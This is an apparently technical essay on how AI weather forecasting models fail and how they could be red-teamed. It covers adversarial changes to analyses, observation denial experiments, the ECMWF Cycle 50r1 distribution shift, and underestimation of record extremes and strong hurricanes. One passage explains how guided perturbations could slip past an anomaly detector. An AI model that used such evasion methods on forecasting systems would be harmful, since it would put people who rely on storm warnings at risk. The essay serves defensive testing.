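Many weather services already have a physics-based forecast to compare with the AI one. If forecasters consult it only when the AI forecast is alarming, they will miss concealed storms, as Imgrund and colleagues point out. The solution is to compare every forecast automatically and flag any storm that appears in one model but not the other. ECMWF and NOAA run both kinds of model every day, so this would take them little extra work.

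Most flags raised by comparing an AI model with a physics-based one would be false alarms. If the two models disagree seriously about a storm on 20 days a year and an attack happens once in ten years, 200 of the 201 flags in that decade would come from ordinary disagreement, even if the comparison caught the attack. That seems tolerable, because forecasters have to look into such disagreements anyway. A more serious weakness is that both models usually start from the same analysis. The comparison catches changes to the analysis that exploit a fault in the AI model, but it misses changes to which the real atmosphere is sensitive, because both forecasts then go wrong together. A physics-based forecast from another centre's analysis would be a better check, although the two centres use many of the same satellites.

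Comparing several AI models takes even fewer resources, but how well it protects against error depends on how independent the models' faults are. If an altered input triggers a fault in each of three models one time in ten, it does so in all three at once one time in a thousand when the faults are independent, and up to one time in ten when they share a cause. Selz and Craig's results give reason to expect shared causes. Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM have quite different designs, yet small errors grew in very similar patterns in all three once the researchers had removed the numerical noise. All six AI models in the study were trained on ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analyses, and their size and design had little effect on the result. NOAA's AIGFS is a retrained version of a Google DeepMind model, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that the atmosphere itself is sensitive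 to the altered input.

The models do differ in some respects, however. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers let four of them run freely for 30 days, then inserted temperatures from ERA5 and looked at how winds and other values responded. Aurora and Prithvi-WxC responded most strongly and GraphCast least. An altered input might likewise affect some models much more than others, and a wide spread between them would be a useful warning. Agreement is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, particularly since an attacker with the weights of several public models could search for one change that causes errors in all of them.

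Mahendran and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for anomalies alongside ordinary IT security. Monitoring is worthwhile even if it catches only accidental faults, but Imgrund and colleagues found that even an idealised test of the input's variance missed nearly all their attacks. A detector could also look for the upper-level pattern that Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera found, by comparing the height profile of each new analysis correction with past ones, but their guided method shows how an attacker might evade this check. The guided changes were smaller than the adversarial ones, had a more natural height profile, and took 8.4 seconds per event to compute instead of 14.1. At the two strongest settings, they still brought every extreme point below the threshold. The team applied these changes to a forecast state, so an attacker would also have to produce a real analysis to match.

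Adversarial training tries to repair the model instead. Developers compute damaging changes, add them to the training inputs and teach the model to give the right answer anyway. Mahendran and colleagues include it among their recommended defences. For photographs the right answer is simply the old label. The equivalent for weather would be to pair the altered analysis with the weather that followed the unaltered one:

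f(x + δ) should equal A(x)

This is correct if δ came from an attacker. But on another day the atmosphere may really be in state x + δ, and then the correct forecast is A(x + δ). The model receives the same numbers in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Attacks are rare or absent, whereas small real differences occur every day, so training a model to ignore them could do more harm than good. For example, it could make ensembles too narrow and lower the forecast chance of a storm from 30 per cent to 5, which is the more serious kind of error for the builder. Models that already react too weakly to tiny differences would react even more weakly.

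Developers could reduce this risk by training only on changes that the real atmosphere could not produce, such as winds that don't fit the pressure field. Or they could run a physics-based model from each altered analysis and use its forecast as the training target, though this would take much more computing and the target would include that model's errors. Either way, they should check afterwards that the AI model still responds to ordinary analysis errors as strongly as before, because a model that ignored its input would also score well on a count of failed attacks.

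The remaining option is to use only trusted data. Imgrund and colleagues make this a condition for large-scale use of AI models, because no weather model yet has a mathematical guarantee of robustness to small changes in its input. Few services could meet this condition. Satellites supply nearly 90 per cent of the data in the analysis, and by their count American agencies operate 49 of the contributing satellites, European agencies 14 and Chinese agencies 3. A European service that used only European satellites would lose most of these and make less accurate forecasts every day to prevent an attack that may never happen. It would still be exposed to instrument faults and to intruders in its own network. A service would lose less accuracy if it gave less weight to sources that are hard to verify, or required a second source before a surprising reading could change the analysis much.

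The advice to hold back AI models in particular also assumes that false data distort their forecasts more than those of physics-based models, which use the same observations. ECMWF could test this by running IFS from one of the altered analyses, interpolated to the IFS grid, and checking whether the storm disappears from that forecast too.

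## Missing observations and changed inputs

An AI weather model can lose skill in ordinary weather, without any interference, because its input data have changed. ECMWF saw this while preparing to replace Cycle 49r1 of IFS with Cycle 50r1, which went live on 12 May 2026. The new cycle includes a new ocean and sea-ice model (Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling, 2025, *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1*). Its analyses were more accurate than the old ones, and IFS made better forecasts from them, but the AI model, AIFS, made worse ones. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that errors in AIFS forecasts of temperature two metres above the ground rose by up to 20 per cent.

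A better input can produce a worse forecast. Suppose the old analyses put the average winter temperature over a stretch of sea ice at −20 °C, and the new analyses correctly put it at −24 °C. A model trained on the old analyses treats −24 °C as a cold spell. Cold spells in its training data usually faded, so it predicts warming that doesn't happen.

### Why some models suffered and others didn't

ECMWF was also running four AI models from other developers. In *Farewell to the external AI models*, Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026) started each one from the old and the new analyses for the same two months, 21 January to 20 March 2026. GraphCast and Aurora got worse with the new analyses, like AIFS. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet did about as well with both, so they also gained nothing from the better analyses.

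The three models that lost skill had all been fine-tuned, meaning they had extra training to adapt them to live analyses. Fine-tuning produces the best forecasts as long as the character of the analyses doesn't change. Five models and one upgrade are not much evidence, but *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), which presents a version of AIFS for forecasts several weeks ahead, also describes fine-tuning as tying a model's skill to the source of its analyses. The paper therefore pairs the fine-tuned model with a companion trained only on ERA5.

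GraphCast's forecasts became colder over north-eastern Europe and Russia, possibly because of the new treatment of sea ice. Its average temperature error over the northern hemisphere hardly changed, so hemisphere-wide averages hid this part of the problem.

For conditions above the surface, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues scored each forecast against the set of analyses it started from, old or new, so the reference also changed. If the new analyses show colder sea ice, a forecast that still has the old temperatures scores worse against them, even if the forecast itself is the same as before. For surface conditions, the researchers avoided this problem by scoring against thermometer readings.

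ECMWF had about five months of prototype analyses from the new cycle to retrain AIFS. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using them. When the final round of training used only the prototype data, the model either overfitted or failed to learn how the new analyses behave, depending on the learning rate. Mixing the prototype data with older operational analyses worked better. The resulting AIFS v2 clearly beat its predecessor when both started from the new analyses.

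The repair was incomplete in the Arctic. v2's errors in near-surface temperature there, measured against the analyses, were up to 30 per cent larger than those of the old AIFS with the old analyses. Clare and colleagues call the remaining effect small, which is hard to reconcile with that figure, though the increase looks smaller against real observations. The likely cause is a shortage of winter data. The prototype analyses covered mid-May to September and one winter month, December 2024, while Chantry and colleagues scored the model from January to March.

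ECMWF found the problem in advance and switched both systems on the same day. It also stopped running the four outside models in real time, partly because of these results. Anyone still starting a downloaded copy of GraphCast or an old version of AIFS from ECMWF's public analyses would probably have received worse forecasts from 12 May, with no error message.

### Four kinds of observation withheld

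Meteorologists' standard way to measure how much a forecast depends on its input is the observation denial experiment. They rerun past forecasts without one kind of observation and compare the results with a control run that uses all of them. The method predates AI models. Sarah Dance of the University of Reading notes that new satellites cost billions of pounds, so people deciding whether to build one need this kind of evidence of what it would add. The World Meteorological Organization holds a workshop on such results every four years.

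ECMWF's memorandum comparing IFS and AIFS applies observation denial to an AI model, apparently for the first time across several kinds of observation. The researchers ran IFS's data assimilation five times over June to August 2022 and December 2022 to February 2023, once with all observations and once with each of four sets withheld. They then started both IFS and AIFS from the same analyses, so any difference in how much the forecasts worsened came from the forecast models. They did not retrain AIFS for the reduced data, and they scored every forecast against ECMWF's operational analyses, which had used the full set of observations.

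| Observations withheld | Main effect in the troposphere | Loss in AIFS compared with IFS |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional: stations, ships, buoys, balloons, aircraft | Largest loss in the northern hemisphere | At least double for tropical winds; the most consistent increase elsewhere |
| Microwave radiation measured by satellite | Largest loss in the southern hemisphere | At least double for tropical winds |
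| Infrared radiation measured by satellite | Smaller loss, clearest in the southern hemisphere | At least double for tropical winds |
| Radio occultation: bending of navigation signals | Smaller loss, clearest in the southern hemisphere | About the same |

The tropical figures compare percentage increases in error for winds at 200 hPa, roughly 12 kilometres up, on day 5 of the forecast. Outside the tropics, AIFS also tended to lose more accuracy than IFS, but by a smaller margin.

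The losses were modest in absolute terms. Outside the tropics, AIFS lost the most skill in the northern hemisphere without conventional data and in the southern hemisphere without microwave data, about six hours at day 5 in each case. With all observations, AIFS was ahead of IFS by around half a day in the north and a day in the south. By these figures, AIFS without any balloon, aircraft or station reports would still have been slightly ahead of IFS with all of them.

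Radio occultation is an exception. Its strongest effect is in the lower stratosphere, where withholding it badly degraded IFS forecasts. The AIFS version in the test had only one level above 100 hPa and already forecast poorly there, so it had less accuracy to lose. Its smaller loss therefore has little to do with robustness.

### Two explanations for the larger loss

The researchers suggest that AIFS is more sensitive to errors in the analysis because its own errors are smaller. A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. If errors from the starting state and errors from the model are independent, they combine through their squares:

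forecast error² = (error from the starting state)² + (error from the model)²

Suppose IFS's wind forecast is typically wrong by 8 metres per second and AIFS's by 6, and that withholding some observations adds 2 to the squared error of each. IFS's error rises by 1.6 per cent, to √66 = 8.12, and AIFS's by 2.7 per cent, to √38 = 6.16. Measured as a percentage increase in error, the same damage to the analysis therefore looks about 1.8 times as large in AIFS.

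AIFS's errors were mostly 10 to 25 per cent smaller than IFS's, so this effect alone would usually be less than the doubling in the tropics. The calculation assumes that both models amplify the extra starting error equally, which may not be true.

The other explanation is distribution shift. Removing conventional data made the analyses less accurate and also changed their averages and variability. Average sea-level pressure fell by up to 2 hPa at high latitudes, the lower tropical atmosphere cooled by more than 0.4 °C in places, and temperatures and winds varied less from day to day. The other denials mostly changed average tropospheric temperatures by less than 0.2 °C. Removing conventional data also caused the most consistent extra loss in AIFS, which would be expected if AIFS performs worse on unfamiliar analyses.

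The seasonal differences, however, fit the first explanation better. The analyses changed in character in both periods, but AIFS degraded more in June to August, when its advantage over IFS was typically twice as large as in December to February. The researchers think that both effects contribute and that distribution shift may well dominate, particularly where the analyses changed most.

To separate the effects of distribution shift from those of lost information, they propose fine-tuning AIFS on the analyses from each denial and repeating the forecasts. Fine-tuning can teach the model what the poorer analyses look like, but it can't restore the information that the missing observations would have supplied. If it reduced a 6 per cent loss to 4 per cent, for example, distribution shift would account for at least a third of the original loss. The remaining loss would be harder to interpret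 because the two test periods supply only six months of such analyses, and the Arctic errors in AIFS v2 show that a few months of data can leave a model only partly adapted.

### Forecasts made directly from observations

AIFS has some protection against missing data because it starts from an IFS analysis. When a satellite fails, IFS's data assimilation still has the background, which contains information from earlier observations. Models that forecast directly from observations lack this protection. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) warns that relying on them would make forecasting more vulnerable to interruptions, calibration changes and upgrades in the observing network.

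*Skillful weather predictions from observations alone* (McNally, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) describes ECMWF's first denial experiments with its experimental model AI-DOP. The model was trained on all its usual observations from 2004 to 2021, then made forecasts for June to August 2022 with one kind of observation withheld at a time. Some losses of forecast skill were far larger than in IFS, by up to two orders of magnitude according to ECMWF's memorandum. A denial that raised IFS's error by 1 per cent could therefore, in the worst case, have roughly doubled AI-DOP's.

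McNally and colleagues report that AI-DOP could not forecast temperature without conventional data. Losing microwave data also harmed AI-DOP much more than IFS, and they suspect that the model relied on these data too heavily. But the comparison was uneven, because IFS used more than a hundred channels from each of five advanced infrared sounders, while AI-DOP used 17 channels from one. AI-DOP also had no radio occultation data, so it had fewer substitutes for the missing microwave data. The researchers stress that these were early results and expect them to change.

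A further, more encouraging experiment compared two versions of the model, one trained with data from a microwave instrument on the Metop-A satellite and one trained without it. Both were tested in a period when the instrument supplied no data. The version trained with the instrument's data made some better forecasts, so that training still helped after the data stopped.

AI-DOP has since become more accurate. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues report in *AI-DOP* that, in June 2022 forecasts for the northern hemisphere, its two-metre temperatures started with an error of 1.8 °C, compared with 2.4 °C for IFS at the same resolution. Progress on robustness is less clear. A prototype was running daily by April 2026, when Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Direct Observation Prediction*, still listed the loss of an instrument among the challenges of running it in real time. The August memorandum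 likewise treats AI-DOP's robustness as something ECMWF has yet to establish.

ECMWF's *Machine learning opens new opportunities for global reanalysis* offers some indirect evidence from a related model, AIFS-DOP, which reconstructed the weather from 1981 to 2022 using observations alone. Its upper-level winds were nearly as accurate as ERA5's at the same resolution when checked against independent measurements. The model evidently works with sparse data, but a sudden loss of data would be a harder test if its training included similarly sparse periods.

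### Preparing a model for gaps

ECMWF's researchers suggest either training AI-DOP to allow for missing data or fine-tuning it after an instrument is lost. Fine-tuning takes time, and forecasts have to go out in the meantime. Withholding data at random during training, an obvious way to prepare the model for missing data, may not be enough. *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (2026) tested a related method on three networks of detectors, outside weather forecasting. With half the sensors not working, an ordinary model lost between 10 and 50 percentage points of the advantage it had gained from combining them. A model that also estimated the missing sensors' contribution at forecast time lost at most 1 point. A test that kept the trained weights fixed and changed only this step showed that the benefit came from estimating the missing contribution,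 not from the training alone.

Several new weather models do well when data go missing at random. ObsCast, the model in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026), lost almost no accuracy when its developers withheld 30 per cent of surface stations, and only a little when they withheld 50 per cent. *TSSM* (2026) describes a model for individual stations that kept about 96 per cent of its accuracy with 80 per cent of recent observations missing. But ObsCast still had all its other inputs, and TSSM still had complete records from a year or more earlier. ObsCast's developers also scored its forecasts against its own analyses.

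Random gaps are also the easiest kind to fill, because a missing station usually has working neighbours. In the earlier example of ten stations, where each reading and the background had a typical error of 1 °C, the analysis had an expected error of 0.30 °C. Losing five stations raises this to 0.41 °C. Losing all ten leaves only the background, with an error of 1 °C. Real failures are often closer to losing all ten, since a satellite failure removes all of that satellite's measurements and a broken data link can cut off a whole country's data. A model that performs well with a random 50 per cent of observations removed may still fail when one instrument is lost.

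### A real gap in the microwave record

*HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes an unplanned loss of observations. HealDA is a machine-learned replacement for data assimilation, built by researchers at Nvidia, NOAA and the research organisation MITRE. It turns 24 hours of observations into an analysis without a background. The archive for its test year, 2022, had short gaps in the satellite microwave data and some outages that lasted about a month.

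During the outages, errors in most parts of the analysis rose by about 5 to 10 per cent. Errors in humidity about 3 kilometres up and in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface spiked more sharply, and some of these spikes coincided closely with missing microwave data in May 2022. Gupta and colleagues suspect that mistakes in preparing the archive, not satellite failures, caused the long outages. The model didn't receive the data in either case, so the measurement is still useful, but it doesn't show how an operational service would have coped.

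HealDA receives a map of which observations are present, so it can distinguish a missing value from a measured zero. Gupta and colleagues think this helped it stay fairly stable, and they expect that adding a background forecast would reduce the effect of long outages. The study reports errors in the analysis but not how much worse the forecasts became during the gaps.

### Using denial experiments as a red team

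A red team could adopt the denial experiment almost unchanged. It alters one thing at a time, covers enough days to separate a real effect from chance, and gives AI and physics-based models the same input. Meteorologists also have years of results for comparison. IFS's losses in the new memorandum were mostly very similar to those from seven years earlier, so an AI model that reacts quite differently would stand out.

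The usual design needs some changes because it was meant for assessing the value of instruments. ECMWF left out the first four days of each period to let the analyses adjust to the missing data. That makes sense when deciding whether a satellite is worth its price, but a forecaster needs to know how quickly skill falls after a failure. Seasonal averages are also a poor guide to a single storm. Testers could select the days with damaging weather and calculate what users like the builder would have lost with and without the data.

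Red-teamers should also check whether the forecast becomes less confident. If losing a satellite makes an ensemble's errors larger, its spread should widen too. The memorandum reports tests of only the single-forecast version of AIFS, so its results don't show whether the spread would widen. HealDA produces one analysis with no estimate of its uncertainty, and ensembles started from it tend to have too little spread in the first days.

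Software upgrades should get the same testing as lost instruments. ECMWF's test of Cycle 50r1 is a good example. Before the upgrade, ECMWF started the existing AI model from prototype analyses, scored it against observations as well as analyses, and looked at maps as well as averages. Organisations that run someone else's model on ECMWF's analyses need to repeat the test, since ECMWF checks only the models it runs.

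A red team would look for the most damaging loss of observations, which may involve several instruments that can normally stand in for one another. With 20 instruments there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Testing them all on IFS or AIFS would take a great deal of computing, because each group needs its own months of data assimilation. Gradients could shorten the list. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) applies sensitivity methods from conventional forecasting to the model behind AI-DOP, and Boucher and colleagues used the model's gradients to trace which observations mattered most for a storm that hit Ireland in November 2022.

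Models that work directly from observations are probably the most fragile, but they also take the least computation to test thoroughly, so testers might not need a shortlist. HealDA produces an analysis in under a second, and a ten-day forecast from it takes less than a minute on one processor. At a minute per forecast and two forecasts a day for 90 days, testing all 1,140 groups of three would take about 34 hours on 100 processors.

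## Weather more extreme than anything in the training data

An AI weather model can also fail with complete observations and a sound analysis, because the weather is more extreme than anything in its training data. In the heat wave of June 2021, the Canadian village of Lytton reached 49.6 °C, 4.6 °C above the country's previous record. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (Whittaker and Di Luca, 2025) cites an evaluation of three early AI models' forecasts for that week. All three underestimated the peak temperatures. Near Vancouver, Seattle and Portland, their errors were more than twice as large as those of ECMWF's physics-based model, and in Portland up to four times as large.

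The equations in a physics-based model apply at 49 °C just as they do at 40 °C, but an AI model learns only from its training record, which doesn't determine what the model should predict in conditions hotter, windier or stormier than any in that record.

### How an average hides a missed record

Developers train many of these models to minimise squared error, which favours cautious forecasts. Suppose that five days ahead a city has an 80 per cent chance of a 34 °C afternoon and a 20 per cent chance of 44 °C. The single number with the smallest expected squared error is the average:

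0.8 × 34 + 0.2 × 44 = 36 °C

If the hot outcome happens, the forecast is 8 °C too low, even though it reflects the chances perfectly. A model trained on few or no examples of such heat may underestimate the chance of the hot outcome and do worse.

The usual scores barely register a miss like this. Take a model whose forecasts are off by 1.5 °C on 999 days and by 10 °C on the one day that breaks a record. Its root mean square error, the standard score, is

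√[(999 × 1.5² + 10²) ÷ 1000] = 1.53 °C

Missing the record by 10 °C, the worst forecast in almost three years, adds only 0.03 °C to the model's error score. A second model that misses the record by the same amount but is off by 1.45 °C on ordinary days scores 1.48 °C. It would rank above a model that was off by 1.5 °C every day, including the day of the record. Global averages dilute such misses further. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues note in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) that tropical cyclones occupy only about 0.5 per cent of grid points in global climate simulations.

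### Taking strong storms out of the training data

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest evidence on extrapolation. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. The researchers created artificial gray swans by removing certain storms from the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 and training FourCastNet on the rest.

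| Training data | Forecasts of the strongest storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, all strong storms kept | About the same |
| All strong tropical storms removed, also about a quarter of the data | Storms stop strengthening, or weaken |
| Strong storms removed in the western Pacific only | Some skill in the western Pacific |
| Strong storms removed in the North Atlantic only | Some skill in the North Atlantic |

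To remove the strong storms, they deleted every moment when sea-level pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which in ERA5 roughly corresponds to hurricanes of Categories 3 to 5. They trained 25 versions of the model, five on each dataset, from different random starting weights. They then tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5 in ERA5. Each version forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states at a given stage, for a total of 5,100 forecasts per dataset.

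Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 kilometres per hour in a single day in 2023. Nearly all forecasts from the model versions trained on strong storms predicted that Lee's pressure would fall below 970 hPa, but about a day late. Every forecast from the versions trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening and then slowly recovering, with its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. Emergency managers using those forecasts would have seen a moderate Category 3 hurricane and no sign that the forecast was wrong.

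The results were similar for the other storms. When the forecast began before a storm was strong, the versions trained without strong storms did reasonably well for about a day, until the real pressure approached 988 hPa. After that, their predicted storms almost stopped strengthening. When the forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in training, they predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

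These versions matched the others on global weather, on Category 1 and 2 storms, and even on the tracks of the Category 5 storms. A developer who looked only at the standard scores would have seen no sign of a problem. The version with a random quarter of its data removed rules out a shortage of data as the cause.

FourCastNet could apply some of what it learned about tropical cyclones in one ocean to those in another. When trained without strong western Pacific storms, it still forecast that all 13 storms tested there would strengthen, many of them to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13, it did about as well as when trained on the full data. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics remained in every dataset but didn't help, because their pressure and wind develop differently. They draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw it from condensing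 moisture.

The researchers also checked whether the winds in the forecast storms balanced the pressure, as they nearly do in real cyclones. The winds were out of balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre, and the versions trained on all the data did no better than those trained without strong storms. A red team that relied on this check could not have told the useful forecasts from the dangerous ones.

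Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, an early model, and only on tropical cyclones. They expect newer models to have the same weakness because those models learn in a similar way.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested AI models on weather records broken after the training period. For every land grid cell outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They counted 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind in 2020. They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, plus the operational versions of the first two, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast.

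Most of the AI models beat HRES across all days, but on record-breaking cases HRES had smaller errors than all five at nearly all forecast lengths, with the widest gap in the first few days. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. HRES errors hardly grew for cold records, and it underestimated heat and wind records only slightly.

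Zhang and colleagues describe the pattern as a soft cap on forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data. A hard cap at an old record of 40 °C would make forecasts at least 1 °C too low on a 41 °C day and at least 5 °C too low on a 45 °C day.

A model that forecasts the average of possible outcomes could also fall short on extremes without having a cap. In the example of the two outcomes, the forecast of 36 °C would be 4 °C too low on a day that reached 40 °C and 8 °C too low on one that reached 44 °C, whether or not the model had a cap. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) make the general objection in *Beyond the record* that even an ideal forecast of the average falls further short as researchers select more extreme outcomes. The objection doesn't apply to the Hurricane Lee result, which compared versions of one model that all average in the same way.

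Testing only on days when a record fell also ignores false alarms, so a model that forecast a record every day would score well. Zhang and colleagues knew this and ran other checks, including one that counted false alarms, and HRES still did better. Zhang then co-wrote a reassessment, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared HRES with three AI models on the records of 2022. The first three columns below restate its results for heat, for forecasts made one to ten days ahead, as counts per 100 records that occurred. The costs apply the earlier calculation to users who would lose $100,000 in an unprotected event and pay either $10,000 or $60,000 for protection.

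| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms | Cost at 10,000 | Cost at 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 | 6.2 million | 13.8 million |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 | 7.6 million | 10.6 million |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 | 7.7 million | 9.6 million |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 | 8.5 million | 10.4 million |
| No forecast, never protect | 0 | 100 | 0 | 10 million | 10 million |

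HRES is the best of these for the builder, who pays 10,000, and the worst for a user who pays 60,000. The published scores show the same reversal. HRES generally wins when only actual records count, but it loses at longer range under a score that also counts false alarms. That score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss, but a miss costs the builder nine times as much as a false alarm. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that the score may not suit users for whom misses are expensive.

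They also found that the models contain roughly the same information about coming records once each is statistically corrected, though Pangu-Weather contains somewhat less. A user of Aurora could therefore avoid many misses by acting when the forecast comes within a degree or two of the record, but would also get more false alarms.

### What ensembles change

An ensemble can keep the possible outcomes separate instead of averaging them into one number. In the example, about a fifth of a good ensemble's members would show 44 °C. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles from Google DeepMind with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on the heat records of 2022, up to five days ahead.

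| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Typical error of the ensemble average on records |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based | 39–45% | 2.8–4.1 °C |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 1.4–2.9 °C |
| GenCast, operational version | 11–21% | 1.4–2.9 °C |

London broke its heat record on 19 July 2022. Twelve hours earlier, every member of the physics-based ensemble still forecast too low a temperature, while the AI ensembles gave the actual temperature a substantial chance. A routine statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share of complete misses to 9–16 per cent, so part of its problem is easy to fix. The AI ensembles still did better on the scores that also count false alarms.

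The size of the AI ensembles' lead over the physics-based ensemble depends on which dataset is used to check the forecasts. ERA5 had 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022 and ECMWF's operational analyses had 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI ensembles lost much of their advantage when checked against ERA5, but were ahead again when checked against 5,778 weather stations. About half the station records were still hotter than every member of the AI ensembles had forecast, compared with 62–63 per cent for the physics-based ensemble. Some of those misses probably occur because a station can be hotter than the average over its grid cell.

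Van Velthoven and colleagues examined where the improvement comes from by testing four AI ensembles on a coarser grid, using records up to 2021. All four beat ECMWF's ensemble on heat and cold records when scored against ERA5, while the results for wind were mixed. For heat two days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved the overall record score by 21 per cent, but about 99 per cent of that gain came from cases in which no record fell. When the threshold was set above the old record by twice the typical year-to-year variation in the monthly maximum, its overall score was 61 per cent better than ECMWF's, but its error was 18 per cent larger in the cases that passed the threshold. The 18 per cent figure comes from 28 cases, some of which may belong to the same heat wave.

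Fewer false alarms are a benefit, but the builder loses mostly from concealed events, so a 61 per cent better score might not mean fewer unprotected losses. The results for cold were more encouraging. At the same distance beyond the old record, WeatherNext 2's error in the record-breaking range was about half that of ECMWF's ensemble in the cases that actually occurred.

### Why hurricane forecasts can be so good

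AI models have forecast hurricanes very well for two seasons. TechSpot reports preliminary figures from Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami for 13 named storms of 2025. Google DeepMind's five-day track forecasts were off by an average of 165 nautical miles (about 305 kilometres), compared with 360 nautical miles for the main US physics-based model. NOAA rated DeepMind's track forecasts for Hurricane Melissa level with the official ones or slightly better, and far ahead of every other individual model's. Preliminary figures in WPLG Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) also put DeepMind first for intensity. Intensity was hard to forecast that season, since the National Hurricane Center's errors were larger than its five-year average, particularly when storms strengthened rapidly.

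*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by early September 2026, the five-day track errors of DeepMind's model were up to 30 per cent smaller than those of the official forecasts, and its intensity forecasts had been about as accurate. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) describes how, in October, the model correctly predicted the track of Hurricane Isaias at an early stage, when conventional models predicted a path further west.

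A model can have these successes and still fail to extrapolate. A hurricane's track depends mainly on the large-scale winds around it, which needn't be unusual even when the storm is. That is why FourCastNet could predict where Category 5 storms would go without having seen any. But tracks can be rare too. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found Pangu-Weather better than physics-based models on typhoon tracks overall between 2020 and 2024, but worse on sudden turns such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

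DeepMind's model had also been trained on storms as intense as these. The Atlantic had three Category 5 hurricanes in 2025, according to CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University, but the world has five to seven storms of that strength a year. The developers trained the model on 45 years of cyclone records as well as on global weather, so its training data probably included between two and three hundred of them. In this respect it resembles the version of FourCastNet trained on everything, and a tester can't infer from its record how it would handle a storm stronger than any in its training data.

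The cyclone records may also explain why it forecasts intensity so well. Chalumeau and colleagues tested FGN, DeepMind's general ensemble model, which was trained on ERA5 and ECMWF's analyses. FGN located the storm better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025. But its peak winds were too weak, while those of the physics-based ensemble were within 10 per cent of the analysis on average. AI models can also differ greatly from one another, and ECMWF's own had no skill in forecasting hurricane intensity that year.

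More examples of strong events are therefore the most promising remedy. Giving rare events extra weight in training, a common technique, doesn't help with an event that isn't in the data. Sun and colleagues prefer to add strong storms simulated with physics-based models, and Zhang and colleagues suggest the same for record-breaking weather in general. Both groups also discuss building physical laws into the models. FourCastNet's results give some reason to doubt that this would help, because the versions that forecast strong storms well violated the balance between wind and pressure just as badly as the others.

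### Withholding events from training

A red team could repeat the FourCastNet experiment with another model and another kind of event, such as heat waves or extreme rain. Because the withheld events really happened, testers can check the forecasts against observations. The test needs a control model trained with the same amount of ordinary data removed, since a poor result might otherwise only reflect a smaller training set. Testers should also start some forecasts after the event has become more extreme than anything in the training data, because that is when FourCastNet began to predict weakening for storms that were growing.

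Training has to begin from random weights, since an existing model has already learned from the withheld events. The 25 versions of FourCastNet took about seven days each on four processors, or 700 processor-days, and newer models need much more computation. In practice only a developer or a well-funded laboratory can do this. The test also evaluates a training method rather than the model in service, which was trained on the withheld storms. If the method fails to extrapolate from Category 2 to Category 5, that is a strong warning that the model in service may also fail on a storm beyond the record, but it doesn't show how far beyond the record the failures would begin.

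### Scoring records separately

Anyone with an archive of forecasts can score the records, at little cost. The disputes over 2020 and 2022 suggest how to do it. Testers should:

- fix the record for each place and month before looking at the test year
- score every day, and report misses and false alarms separately
- use the full ensemble where one exists
- check the result against weather stations as well as analyses
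- count separate events as well as grid cells, because one heat wave can break records at thousands of neighbouring points.

A model that predicts a local record well may still fail on weather unlike anything in its training data, because the record may be familiar weather elsewhere. An afternoon of 40 °C was new to London in 2022 but would be ordinary in Baghdad, and a model trained on the whole globe might transfer what it learned there, as FourCastNet did between oceans. GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain of 2024 well, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because similar extremes had occurred in other regions. Testers could check whether a record was new only locally by searching the training data for comparable weather anywhere in the world. Even then, tests on past weather can't include a future record that is broken by a wider margin than any before.

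### Searching for a worse version of a real event

Gradients offer a way past that limit. Whittaker and Di Luca started from the atmosphere of 21 June 2021, eight days before the peak of the Canadian heat wave, and looked for a slightly different state that would have led to a hotter one. They used NeuralGCM, which is partly physics-based, and the search balanced two aims:

minimise (a term that falls as the five-day heat rises) + (a penalty for changing the starting state)

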